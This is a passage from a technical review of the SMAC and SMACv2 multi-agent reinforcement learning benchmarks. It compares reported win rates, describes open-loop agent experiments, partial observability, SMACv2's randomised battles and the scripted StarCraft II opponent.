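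In an ablation on 5m_vs_6m, MAPPO won 75% of games, MAPPO with MACA's more elaborate critic network won 79%, and full MACA won 87%. About a third of the gain therefore came from the network and the rest from the new way of assigning credit. Many earlier claims about QMIX's successors lacked this kind of breakdown.

Both papers still used five runs instead of ten, and each chose its own maps. Zhou and colleagues tested only Hard and Super Hard maps. Zhao and Xie tested five maps, of which only 5m_vs_6m is labelled Hard in the benchmark's final list. That list labels 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m Easy and does not include 25m or 8m_vs_9m.

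IPPO's win rate on 5m_vs_6m has a standard deviation of 0.9 points across five runs. A single test of 40 battles at a 78% win rate would vary by about 6.5 points through luck alone, so each reported figure probably averages several tests. A reader has to know how many before comparing it with a score from a single test.

Win rates on 5m_vs_6m are hard to compare across papers. In the 2025 experiment, MACA had the best result at 87%, while MAPPO won 75%. Four years earlier, Yu and colleagues had reported 89% for MAPPO, and Hu and colleagues had reported 90% for both QMIX and VDN. These older scores do not show that MACA is worse, because the earlier runs lasted up to 10 million steps instead of 8 million and used different scoring rules. MACA's lead over the MAPPO trained alongside it is better evidence, though it applies only to MAPPO with those settings.

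## How well agents win without observing the battle

Every battle on a SMAC map begins with the same units in the same places, so a team might win by memorising a list of orders instead of responding to the enemy. Ellis and colleagues tested this by training agents that received no observations of any unit. These agents matched ordinary ones on several maps and failed to learn a good policy on only four.

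### Why a fixed list of orders can be enough

An open-loop policy chooses actions from the time step and the agent's identity alone. For example, it might have agent 3 attack enemy 4 at step 12, whatever has happened so far. A closed-loop policy uses observations. If a battle always starts in the same state, and the same joint action in the same state always has the same result, the best open-loop policy is at least as good as any closed-loop one.

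The proof is short. Suppose a battle lasts at most T steps, and let U be a sequence of joint actions, one for each step. Because nothing is left to chance, U determines every state and every reward, so its return is a single number G(U). A closed-loop policy π, however it uses its observations, ends up playing each sequence U with some probability P(U | π). Its expected return is therefore

Σ P(U | π) G(U) ≤ max G(U),

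since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Each agent can play its own part of the best sequence if it knows the time step and which agent it is.

The scripted enemy counts as part of the environment here, so it too must respond the same way every time. The proof also covers policies that act at random or receive noisy observations. But it shows only that a good sequence exists, and finding one may be very hard. On 5m_vs_6m, the five Marines have 12⁵ joint actions per step and up to 70 steps, so there are about 10³⁷⁸ sequences, including those with invalid actions.

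The argument fails when outcomes are random, because a policy that observes the outcome can choose its next actions accordingly. Suppose a targeted Marine dies at step 5 in some battles and at step 6 in others. A fixed list of actions switches targets at the same step in every battle, so it sometimes wastes a volley or leaves a nearly dead enemy shooting.

SMAC nearly meets the condition. The starting state doesn't vary, and the engine is mostly deterministic. Vinyals and colleagues note that setting a random seed can remove or reduce the remaining randomness. But even small variations matter on a map with little room for error, such as 5m_vs_6m.

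### Agents that know only the time

Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX, with three seeds each. The open-loop agents received only the time step and their own agent number, while the closed-loop agents received the usual observations plus the time step. During training, MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixing network received the global state in both versions, as CTDE allows. The researchers trained open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

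| Maps | Result for the open-loop agents |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | MAPPO did as well as with observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | Both methods did well, but much worse than with observations |
| MMM2 | QMIX did well |
| 2c_vs_64zg | QMIX did well, but MAPPO learned nothing |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | Neither method learned a good policy |

The results on 3s5z and 1c3s5z are the most striking, because agents with no information about any unit's type or health won just as often as agents that had it. Samvelyan and colleagues expected agents on these mixed-army maps to learn which units to protect and which to attack. The result on bane_vs_bane is less surprising, since nearly untrained agents already win most of their battles there.

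The kiting map, 3s_vs_5z, is not among the four failures. Much of kiting depends on rhythm rather than close attention to the pursuer, and an open-loop agent always receives the current timestep as input.

An open-loop team that wins a scenario proves that winning it doesn't require full observations, but a team that loses may have missed a winning sequence of actions, as MAPPO did on 2c_vs_64zg, where QMIX found one. Observations may also help agents during training even if the finished policy doesn't need them. Results on corridor and 6h_vs_8z are sensitive to how agents explore, so failures there do not alone prove that a team must observe the battle to win.

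Ellis and colleagues conclude that randomness is either absent from the challenge or not tested on the vast majority of SMAC maps. They report that the open-loop agents did significantly worse overall, so observation helps on many maps, even where a team can win some battles without it. The results do not show that ordinary agents ignore what they observe. A team with full observations may react to the enemy on 3s5z even though another team wins there without doing so, and the two cannot be distinguished by win rate.

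### What the action mask gave away

Like the ordinary agents, the open-loop agents had the action mask, which shows which enemies are within firing range. They could therefore adjust their actions somewhat during the battle instead of following a fixed list of orders.

Suppose all five agents on 5m_vs_6m always prefer to attack enemy 1, then enemy 2, and so on up to enemy 6, and otherwise to move east. If only enemies 2 and 4 are in range, the mask rules out the other attacks and all five Marines fire at enemy 2. Once it dies, that attack is no longer valid and they turn to enemy 4. With no enemy in range, they walk east. These fixed preferences are enough for the team to advance, focus its fire and switch targets at the right moment. They are close to the hand-written rule that Foerster and colleagues tested in the original StarCraft.

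The mask contains no health values, so a wounded Marine gets no signal to retreat, and agents can't pick out the weakest enemy. That fits the failure on 5m_vs_6m, where the team has to pull back wounded units as well as focus its fire.

The experiment does not separate two possible explanations for the high open-loop scores. The battles may be so repetitive that a fixed sequence of orders works, or the mask may supply enough information for a crude but adaptive rule. Removing the mask and letting invalid orders do nothing would distinguish the two, but Ellis and colleagues report no such test of open-loop agents on the original maps. Under either explanation, agents do not need SMAC's detailed observations on the maps where open-loop agents matched ordinary ones.

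### Predicting the value of a battle with everything hidden

A further experiment measured how much QMIX's learned values depend on observations. Ellis and colleagues trained three QMIX teams on each map and recorded their battles, 8,192 for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained a new network of the same design to reproduce the first team's estimates of the team value, Q_tot, with some of its input blanked out. In the most extreme case, they blanked out all the observations and the entire state, leaving only the passage of time.

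The error was the root-mean-square difference between each prediction and the original estimate. Dividing it by the mean value on that map gave the relative error. On corridor the error was 0.55 and the mean value 7.0, so the relative error was 7.8%.

Ellis and colleagues report that, with everything hidden, the error peaks at about 15% and is 5–10% for most of a battle. They take this as evidence that the task needs little information beyond the time step. Their summary fits most maps but not 5m_vs_6m, where the error averaged 21%.

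| Map | Error, everything hidden | Error, nothing hidden | Added by hiding | Open-loop agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 14 | 7.3 | Failed |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 5.2 | 7 | Failed |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | QMIX did well, MAPPO failed |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 | Failed |
| corridor | 7.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 | Failed |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | Did well |
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | Did well |

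*Errors as a percentage of the mean value. The differences come from unrounded figures.*

The column for nothing hidden serves as a baseline because the new network makes mistakes even with full information. Hiding everything quadrupled the error on 2c_vs_64zg and more than doubled it on corridor and 6h_vs_8z. Ellis and colleagues call the errors with everything hidden "not much higher" than the baseline, which is fair for 27m_vs_30m but not for those three maps. The added error agrees fairly well with the open-loop results. It is at least 4.2 points on all four maps where the open-loop agents failed and at most 2.5 on the two where both methods did well.

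On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding all information about enemies raised the error from 1.8% to 7.0%, almost as high as with everything hidden. Enemy health alone accounted for most of the increase. Hiding information about allies barely changed the error. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, hiding everything about allies except their last actions gave an error of 4.9%, and hiding those actions too raised it to 7.6%.

Even a very accurate prediction of the value would not show that an agent can do without observations, because the agent needs to know which action is best. On 5m_vs_6m, one Marine's shot earns about 0.23 points of reward, and the typical error with everything hidden was 1.71 points, more than the reward for seven shots. On corridor, the error of 0.55 is about four-fifths of the reward for killing one Zergling. A network can predict the value of a battle to within 8% and still fail to identify which Zergling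 to attack.

The values also came from teams that could observe the battle. A team that always responds well to small variations will win at about the same pace each time, so its remaining reward can be predicted from the elapsed time even if the team needs its observations to win. The open-loop experiment is stronger evidence because its agents had to win without observing the battle.

### Why wide views leave little to share

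Partial observability is supposed to make teamwork in SMAC hard, since each agent lacks information that its teammates have. Ellis and colleagues argue that partial observability is meaningful only when one agent observes something that bears on a teammate's present or future choice and the teammate can't see it or work it out.

If a lack of randomness makes every battle unfold in the same way, an agent can learn to tell from the timestep alone what is happening out of its sight. Its teammates' observations then add no information, so the team avoids the problem of acting on different partial information, which makes Dec-POMDPs so hard in the worst case.

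Even when battles vary, little is hidden from SMAC agents because they can see to a distance of 9 but shoot only to a distance of 6. If two Marines stand 2 apart and one shoots at a wounded enemy 6 away, the enemy is at most 8 from the other Marine, which can therefore see it and its health. Any two teammates no more than 3 apart can each see every enemy that the other can shoot.

If two Marines stand 5 apart, an enemy on the far side of the first may be 11 from the second. The second Marine cannot see the enemy from there, but it could not shoot it either. If the Marine walks towards the fight, the enemy comes into view at 9, well before it comes into range. The hidden information matters only for deciding whether to walk that way, and the armies start close enough together that finding the enemy is seldom a problem.

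On 1o_10b_vs_1r, a map outside SMAC's list where information is scarce, ten Banelings and an Overseer (an unarmed flying scout) have to find and kill one Roach, a ranged Zerg unit. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023) reports that QMIX won 39% of its battles there with a sight range of 5 and 63% with a range of 10.

Agents that could see the whole battle would still have to work together to avoid overkill, so SMAC can test coordination even on maps where it hardly tests reasoning about unseen events.

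### Reasoning or habit

Agents that train together may succeed by settling on a convention, a habit that works only because every member of the team follows it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a small game to show this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. Four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and they share a reward for correct guesses. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions.

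Agents with memory scored 9.97 and agents without it scored 9.59. Blind agents, which saw nothing, not even the time step, still scored about 9. All the agents had settled into fixed patterns, so they had nothing to infer. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a different pattern, every kind of agent dropped to between 4 and 5.

They then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated a cycle of actions but started each game at a random point in it. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The learning method could always use observations, but did not need to in the original game. This supports Ellis and colleagues' diagnosis of SMAC, although a guessing game has no units, terrain or enemy.

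In a larger study, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, with ten seeds each. Memory significantly improved the return in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, but it did so on all nine of the original SMAC maps they tested, including 2s3z, 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m. They ran these maps in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC that does not use StarCraft II.

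The gains from memory may be consistent with the open-loop results, even though the largest gains came on 2s3z and 3s5z, where agents without observations had matched ordinary ones. A recurrent network can count steps, so memory may help by providing a clock, which the open-loop agents had from the start, rather than by helping an agent infer hidden facts. The two simulators also differ, so the results need not agree.

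The same study measured whether one agent's history and current observation help to predict a teammate's next action beyond what the teammate's own history and observation already reveal. This quantity, which the paper calls private information flow, is

I(τⁱ, Oⁱ ; Aʲ | τʲ, Oʲ),

where τ is an agent's past, O its current observation and A its action, and I measures shared information. It is zero if agent *i* knows nothing extra that predicts agent *j*'s choice. Tessera and colleagues compared each estimate with the average obtained after shuffling the actions within each battle, which destroys any real connection. Six of the nine maps exceeded that average.

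This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the view that the original maps contain almost no meaningful partial observability. A map passed if any one agent, under any of the four training set-ups, exceeded the average for shuffled data, so it could pass because of a small chance difference. The researchers also had to compress each agent's past into a network's internal state or a short window of recent steps, so a teammate's data may appear to add information that the agent had already observed.

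An agent can predict a teammate's action without holding any information that the teammate needs. For example, two Marines that follow the same habit may act in related ways even though neither lacks information it needs. A more direct test would give each agent its teammates' observations during the battle and measure how much the team improves.

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, apply a similar standard to single agents. They select tasks on which memory has been shown to improve performance, rather than assuming that hiding part of the state makes a task a test of memory. The nine maps in SMAX meet that standard. The standard is incomplete for teams, however, because an agent can use memory to track its own cooldown without learning anything from its teammates.

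## The randomised successor, SMACv2

A fixed list of orders can win a SMAC battle only because the battle always starts the same way. Ellis and colleagues therefore built SMACv2, which draws new armies and starting positions for every battle. It keeps the StarCraft II engine, the scripted enemy and most of SMAC's rules.

### How a battle is generated

StarCraft II does not allow units of different races on one team, so each SMACv2 map uses a single race. Before every battle, the environment randomly assigns each unit in the agents' army one of three types, with fixed probabilities. One type per race is rare because it would distort the battles if it appeared often.

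| Race | 45% each | 10% | Problem if the rare type were common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | Marine, Marauder | Medivac | Medivacs cannot attack, so battles would drag on |
| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus | Colossi are so powerful that they would decide every battle |
| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling | Agents learn to hide in corners until the enemy's Banelings have exploded |

A team of five has at least one unit of the rare type in about 41% of battles (1 − 0.9⁵). The enemy receives the same unit types as the agents, and if its army is larger, the environment draws the extra units with the same probabilities. An agent may control a Marine in one battle and a Medivac in the next, so it cannot tie a role to its agent number and has to read its unit type from its observation.

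Starting positions follow one of two layouts, equally likely by default. In a "reflect" battle, the environment scatters the agents' units over one side of the map and places the enemies in mirror image on the other. In a "surround" battle, the agents' units start in the centre and the enemies start along the four diagonals, so the team faces attacks from several directions. The map is flat, which rules out terrain tactics such as holding the passage in the corridor scenario.

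SMACv2 also gives each unit type its sight and firing ranges from the real game, whereas SMAC gave every unit a sight range of 9 and a firing range of 6. Melee units are an exception and can choose to attack from a distance of 2, because Ellis and colleagues found that their true range made attacking too difficult.

Each agent also observes its own map coordinates and the direction of its field of view. Ellis and colleagues corrected a fault in the reward that had let a team earn points when enemies healed. Zhou and colleagues describe a further restriction, in which an agent sees a cone in front of its unit instead of a full circle. Users can switch the cone on or off, so agents in two papers that report SMACv2 scores may have seen different amounts of the battle.

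SMACv2 has five army sizes. The armies are equal at 5 v 5, 10 v 10 and 20 v 20, and the agents are outnumbered at 10 v 11 and 20 v 23. Each size is available for all three races, which makes 15 set-ups with names such as terran_5_vs_5 and zerg_20_vs_23.

### The first results

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX for 10 million steps on each set-up, with three seeds. They added an open-loop version of MAPPO.

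The open-loop agents did not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, even those where QMIX and MAPPO both reached high win rates. The open-loop agents apparently still had the action mask, so SMAC's repetitive battles are a more likely explanation than the mask for open-loop success on SMAC, although SMACv2 also differs from SMAC in other ways.

The four ordinary methods won roughly even shares of their battles on the maps with equal armies, where the number of agents made no clear difference. They won far fewer on the uneven maps and very few at 20 v 23. Compared with 10 v 11, 20 v 23 has more units and also a larger enemy advantage (15% more enemies than agents instead of 10%), so the results don't show how much each contributed to the lower win rate. Every method did worst on the Zerg maps.

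QMIX generally did best and learned from fewer battles. Its final scores were well above MAPPO's on protoss_20_vs_20 and protoss_10_vs_11 but similar on most other maps. MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped. IPPO matched MAPPO almost exactly, so the global state seems to have added little.

QPLEX did worse than QMIX, especially at 20 v 20. Unequal tuning may account for some of the gap, as it often did on SMAC, because Ellis and colleagues tuned QMIX and MAPPO on the SMACv2 maps but ran QPLEX with settings from an earlier paper.

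Scores near 50% are also the noisiest to measure. Ellis and colleagues tested each policy in 20 battles at a time, so if a team wins half its battles on average, its score in a single test has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Which changes make the battles hard

To find the source of the difficulty, Ellis and colleagues removed one change at a time and retrained MAPPO on the three 5 v 5 maps.

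| Change to SMACv2 | Effect on MAPPO |
|---|---|
| Fixed starting positions | Win rate close to 100% |
| Only "reflect" or only "surround" battles | About as hard as the mixture |
| A single unit type for the whole army | Much easier for the easiest type of each race |
| SMAC's uniform ranges instead of true ones | Slightly easier |
| No recurrent layer, so no memory | Clearly worse, but the agents still learned reasonable policies |

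Random starting positions add the most difficulty. When they were fixed, MAPPO won nearly every battle even though the armies still varied. Three unit types give only 21 possible armies of five, and a team can apparently learn to handle all of them if the starting positions never change. Replacing the units' true ranges with uniform ones made little difference, so the true ranges add more realism than difficulty.

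Armies of only Zealots or only Zerglings were easier than armies of ranged units. Ellis and colleagues saw in the battles that the scripted enemy chases the agents' units aggressively, so the agents can lure it out of position.

They conclude from the memory test that SMACv2 is hard mainly because agents must cope with many different fights, and only partly because they cannot see everything. *AgentMixer* (2024) supports this view, finding that ordinary MAPPO agents did about as well on SMACv2 as agents given the full state in both training and battle. This does not prove that the hidden information is useless, because a policy can fail to benefit from information that comes in an awkward form, as MAPPO's critic did with SMAC's global state. Together with IPPO's results, though, it suggests that random battles force agents to observe without giving them much to learn from one another.

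### How much the clock reveals

Ellis and colleagues also repeated the test in which a new network predicts QMIX's team values with its inputs hidden, this time on the 5 v 5 maps. The table compares the results with those for 5m_vs_6m, the SMAC map where hiding everything had the largest effect.

| Map | Error, everything hidden | Error, nothing hidden | Added by hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m (SMAC) | 21 | 14 | 7 |
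| protoss_5_vs_5 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| terran_5_vs_5 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| zerg_5_vs_5 | 33 | 16 | 18 |

*Errors as a percentage of the mean value. The differences come from unrounded figures.*

After subtracting the error that remains with nothing hidden, the lowest error on a tested SMACv2 map is 0.12 of the mean value, compared with 0.07 for the highest on a SMAC map. The comparison depends on this subtraction because the raw error is lower on protoss_5_vs_5, a SMACv2 map, than on 5m_vs_6m, a SMAC map.

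Agents also need to observe both armies. On protoss_5_vs_5, hiding all information about enemies added 5.5 points to the error, and hiding all information about teammates added 4.2. Hiding both added 12, more than the sum, perhaps because a network can partly infer one army's condition from the other's. On SMAC's 2c_vs_64zg, by contrast, information about teammates hardly mattered.

### The extended partial observability challenge

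Random battles do not ensure that one agent knows something a teammate needs, so Ellis and colleagues added a harder variant to ensure this, the extended partial observability challenge (EPO). It has one map per race, on which six agents fight five enemies.

1. The first agent to have an enemy within its sight range observes that enemy normally from then on. If several agents spot it in the same step, the environment picks one at random.
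2. At that moment, the environment makes a random draw for each of the other agents, with probability p of success.
3. An agent whose draw succeeds observes the enemy whenever it is in range. An agent whose draw fails receives no information about that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close quarters.
4. If the first spotter dies, the next agent to come within sight of the enemy is guaranteed to observe it, and the environment draws again for all the others.
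5. No agent receives an action mask. An agent that chooses an impossible action does nothing in that step.

With p = 1, every agent can see every enemy in range, but with the recommended setting of p = 0, only one agent at a time can see any given enemy. The others would have to work out from their teammates' behaviour where the enemy is and whether to shoot at it.

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO with three seeds and published the results as learning curves. The teams came close to solving the task in several cases with p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0. The gap was generally smaller for QMIX, which may use the global state better in training.

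The results for p = 0.5 were close to those for p = 0, even though, with six agents, an average of 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 can observe each enemy when p = 0.5, compared with one when p = 0. All six can observe a particular enemy in only one of 2⁵ = 32 cases, so the agents still have to choose targets from different lists.

The size of the gap also depends on the design. When the agents kept the action mask, p made little difference, which Ellis and colleagues attribute to the constant attacking that the mask encourages. The gap was also smaller with five agents instead of six, probably because the teams were too busy learning basic fighting for the choice of target to matter. The final version uses the conditions that showed the effect most clearly. This is sensible for a test of communication, but it makes the gap weak evidence of how much hidden information matters in ordinary SMACv2 battles.

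It is also unclear how much of the gap better teamwork could close. Ellis and colleagues in one place describe p = 0 as meaning that only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If the other agents really cannot attack that enemy, the team cannot focus its fire, and implicit communication could not raise the win rate to its level at p = 1. If they can attack an enemy they do not observe, the gap mostly reflects a lack of coordination, as the designers intended.

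### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Methods that score almost the same on SMAC can score very differently on SMACv2. Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, led by at most four points on most of their SMAC maps. They also trained it on six SMACv2 maps, for 10 million steps with five seeds. HAPPO in the table is a version of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another.

| Map | MACA | MAPPO | IPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
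| protoss_5_vs_5 | 79 | 57 | 54 | 50 |
| terran_5_vs_5 | 74 | 51 | 58 | 56 |
| zerg_5_vs_5 | 63 | 42 | 38 | 43 |
| protoss_10_vs_10 | 76 | 53 | 38 | 22 |
| terran_10_vs_10 | 75 | 40 | 35 | 18 |
| zerg_10_vs_10 | 63 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

*Test win rates in percent.*

MACA's lead over the next-best of the seven methods ranges from 17 to 35 points. HAPPO matched MACA at 99% on SMAC's 3s5z but trailed it by 54 points on protoss_10_vs_10. MAPPO beat IPPO by 15 points or more on two of the three 10 v 10 maps, whereas Ellis and colleagues had found that the two methods performed nearly identically.

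In an ablation on protoss_10_vs_10, MAPPO won 53% of its battles, MAPPO with MACA's more elaborate critic won 56%, and full MACA won 76%. Nearly all of MACA's gain therefore came from the way it assigns credit, though the 56% score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

*MAGIC* (2026), which introduces a method based on agents' causal influence on one another, reports the same pattern on protoss_5_vs_5 over five seeds. Its method won 66.5% of battles, compared with 52.4% for the next-best method, 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX. This 14-point lead is larger than its lead on any of the five SMAC maps in the same comparison, where the lead ranged from about 3 points on 3s5z to 11 on corridor.

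SMACv2 still separates methods by margins large enough to detect with five seeds, but it has not made results easier to compare across papers. MAPPO's win rate on protoss_5_vs_5 is nine points higher in Zhao and Xie's experiment than in *MAGIC*, and QMIX, which generally beat MAPPO in 2023, was 11 points behind it in 2026.

Researchers also train for very different lengths of time. Sun and colleagues allowed 1 million steps on the 5 v 5 maps and 2 million on the 10 v 10 maps, and their method had its largest lead on the bigger maps. Runs this short test how quickly a method learns, but they cannot show whether its rivals would still be behind after 10 million steps. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) warns against ranking its SMACv2 scores alongside the QMIX and MAPPO scores it reports, because its own runs covered far fewer steps.

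Older methods have not caught up on SMACv2 as QMIX did on SMAC. *MASTARS* (2026), which trains agents from recorded battles, used QMIX to produce the recordings and reports that QMIX's win rates stayed well below near-expert level. The comparable recordings in *STAIRS-Former* (2026) come from QMIX teams that won 40–44% of their battles.

These recordings also show that return is only loosely related to win rate. The Protoss teams at 5 v 5 averaged a return of 18.0 and won 41% of their battles, while the Terran teams averaged only 13.1 and won 40%. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that achieved a slightly higher return than QMIX on SMACv2 with about the same win rate. The paper argues that return is the better measure because it is what the agents learn to maximise. That is a fair way to judge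 a learning algorithm, but the designers chose the reward to produce teams that win, so a higher return without more wins shows a weakness in the reward.

The same paper attributes the near-tie to the reward that SMACv2 inherits from SMAC. According to the paper, the resulting payoffs are almost monotonic, so QMIX can already represent them well. If so, SMACv2 tests adaptation to varied battles but gives little advantage to methods whose main strength is representing more complicated payoffs.

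A method can do worse on SMACv2 than on SMAC for more than one reason. Zhou and colleagues found that RODE, which had beaten their own method on corridor, did badly on SMACv2, and suggested that it may learn open-loop policies on SMAC. Another plausible explanation is that RODE's fixed groups of actions lose much of their meaning on SMACv2, even for a team that relies on its observations, because enemy 3 may be a Stalker in one battle and a Zealot in the next.

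### Battles that may be impossible to win

Zhou and colleagues object that the random draw can leave the enemy so much stronger that no method could win every battle. If so, nobody knows how close the best scores are to the highest possible win rate.

This is convincing for the uneven maps, where the size of the agents' disadvantage depends partly on luck. On protoss_20_vs_23, the three extra enemies include at least one Colossus in about 27% of battles (1 − 0.9³) and are all Stalkers or Zealots in the rest.

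The objection is weaker for the even maps, where both armies contain the same unit types and, in "reflect" battles, also have matching positions. MAPPO's near-perfect results with fixed starting positions suggest that random armies alone seldom make a 5 v 5 battle unwinnable, though a bad "surround" position might.

The published scores give a lower limit on the share of battles that can be won. MACA's 79% on protoss_5_vs_5 means that at least about four in five battles there are winnable. To narrow the range, researchers could save a fixed set of starting positions, have many strong teams fight each of them repeatedly, and count those that no team wins. Until then, a score of 75% does not show how much room is left for improvement, although comparing two methods is still fair because both face the same random draw.

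### How much of the randomness papers use

Some researchers switch off part of the randomness. *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (2023) keeps the random positions and true ranges but uses only Stalkers, on the grounds that agents would struggle to form a stable communication protocol in random teams. One of its three maps, protoss_20_vs_23, shares its name with an official map that has mixed armies, so scores reported under that name can come from different tasks. The simpler version can still be useful for studying communication, but it removes unit variety, one of the main sources of SMACv2's difficulty.

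Many papers also use only some of the 15 set-ups. Zhao and Xie tested six, all with equal armies, and *MAGIC* reports results for one. Neither paper includes the 20 v 23 maps, where the 2023 methods did worst.

### New battles from a familiar distribution

SMACv2 draws its training and test battles from the same distribution, so a test battle is new only in details such as the exact position of each unit. At 100 steps per battle, 10 million training steps would cover 100,000 battles, enough for a five-unit team to encounter all but the rarest of the 21 possible armies many times.

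Some papers attribute features to SMACv2 that Ellis and colleagues do not describe. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a natural shift between training and test conditions, and Sun and colleagues mention changes to the map and the objectives. A high score on SMACv2 is good evidence that a team can respond to varied positions, but it does not show that the team could handle a unit type or army size it has never encountered. Researchers could test this with the same software by leaving some armies out of training.

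*AVA* (2025), which proposes a different StarCraft II environment, criticises SMACv2's random selection of units. Players choose armies for strategic reasons, so random mixtures produce battles that would not occur in competitive play, and three unit types per race leave out most of the game's tactical variety. Unrealistic armies matter little if the purpose is to stop agents from memorising a battle, but more if someone treats a SMACv2 score as a measure of skill at StarCraft II.

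The randomness also leaves the opponent unchanged. Every battle uses the same scripted AI, and a team can learn to exploit its habit of leaving its position to chase units, wherever the battle starts. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that SMACv2 is confined to one game and that learning agents control only one side. Connecting two copies of StarCraft II over a local network could let a second group of agents control the enemy army, but they left this for future work.

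## The scripted opponent and agents trained against it

The "built-in AI" that controls the enemy in SMAC and SMACv2 follows much simpler rules than its name suggests. Agents can learn to beat these rules without learning to fight well against other opponents.

### One order per battle

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a short script inside each map file orders the enemy units to attack-move to the agents' starting point. The units walk there, fight anything they meet on the way, and then stand guard. The order never changes during the battle.

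StarCraft II's automatic targeting chooses which agent each enemy unit attacks. According to Deng and colleagues, each unit attacks the nearest agent it can see, based on a "hate value" that also depends on which agents are attacking. Enemy units therefore keep switching targets as the agents move and fire.

The game's code is closed, so Michalski and colleagues reconstructed the targeting for SMAClite through players' documentation and trial and error. In their version, a unit keeps a target that hit it in the previous game step. Otherwise, it drops the target when that target leaves its range and picks the closest enemy, giving priority to healers.

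### Does the difficulty level matter?

SMAC sets the game's AI to level 7, "very difficult", but Samvelyan and colleagues are unclear about what this level does. They write that their experiments, "however", suggest the level "does significantly impact the unit micromanagement of the built-in heuristics", but the "however" makes sense only if a "not" is missing.

Michalski and colleagues concluded that the AI player almost certainly never gives the enemy units an order. They had agents choose random actions on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor, and changed the AI level while keeping the same random seed. The agents' rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. When the researchers removed the AI player from the game, the enemy units still behaved in exactly the same way.

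The test covered three maps and only random agents, but the map script explains the result. The enemy units already have their order when the battle starts, and the engine picks their targets. The "very difficult" label therefore doesn't indicate how well the enemy fights. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) still treats difficulty as one of the two settings that define a SMAC task. If the result holds on every map, two tasks that differ only in difficulty are the same battle.

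SMACv2 needs a different script because its armies start in varying places. *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduced SMAX, explains that the SMACv2 enemy uses global information to find the agents and attacks the closest one. The enemy can switch back and forth between two agents that are about equally close.

### How two Marines beat a Zealot

On the map 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight one Zealot. Deng and colleagues watched replays and saw that the Zealot turns towards whichever Marine is attacking, so the Marines learn to take turns attacking.

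A simplified version shows why this works. The Marines stand 8 distance units apart, with the Zealot halfway between them. Marines and Zealots both walk 2.25 distance units per second, or about 1.1 per time step.

| Step | Action | Zealot's response | Distance to Marine A | Distance to Marine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | A fires | Walks towards A | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 | B fires | Walks towards B | 4.0 | 4.0 |
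| 3 | A fires | Walks towards A | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 | B fires | Walks towards B | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The Zealot has 150 points of health and shield combined, and a Marine's shot does 6 damage, so the Zealot dies after about 25 shots, or 13 seconds. It never hits either Marine, and neither Marine has to move.

If the Zealot instead picks Marine A and sticks to it, Marine B has to fire all 25 shots alone, which takes about 21 seconds with a cooldown of 0.86 seconds. In that time Marine A has to run about 46 distance units on a map only 32 wide. It can move only in the four compass directions, and the Zealot gains ground at every corner. Three hits kill a Marine. Changing only the enemy's targeting rule turns an easy battle into a very hard one.

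Human players also draw an enemy's attacks and then step away. Liquipedia, an encyclopedia written by players, calls this "dancing" in its article *Micro (StarCraft)*. Michalski and colleagues watched a QMIX team play 2s_vs_1sc, where one Stalker backed out only when it was nearly dead, which made the Spine Crawler attack the other. A human opponent can counter this by chasing the wounded unit, but the script never learns to do so.

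A second weakness of the attack-move order is that enemies stay at the agents' starting point if they find nobody there. Deng and colleagues saw agents on 3s5z_vs_3s6z hide, wait for the Zealots to arrive and then kill them one at a time. This also explains why the Zerglings on corridor stopped at the far end of the arena after killing the decoys. The methods of 2019 almost never won on either map, so some of the later rise in win rates may come from agents discovering this flaw. Deng and colleagues report that many trained teams use it on 3s5z_vs_3s6z but do not give a count.

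### SMAC-HARD

Deng and colleagues built SMAC-HARD to vary the enemy's behaviour while keeping the maps. They first tested the idea on 10m_vs_11m with two simple scripts, one that attacks the nearest agent and one that attacks the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO learned to win all or nearly all battles against either script within 2 million steps. When the environment picked one of the two scripts at random for each battle, QMIX won 37% of battles and MAPPO won 39%.

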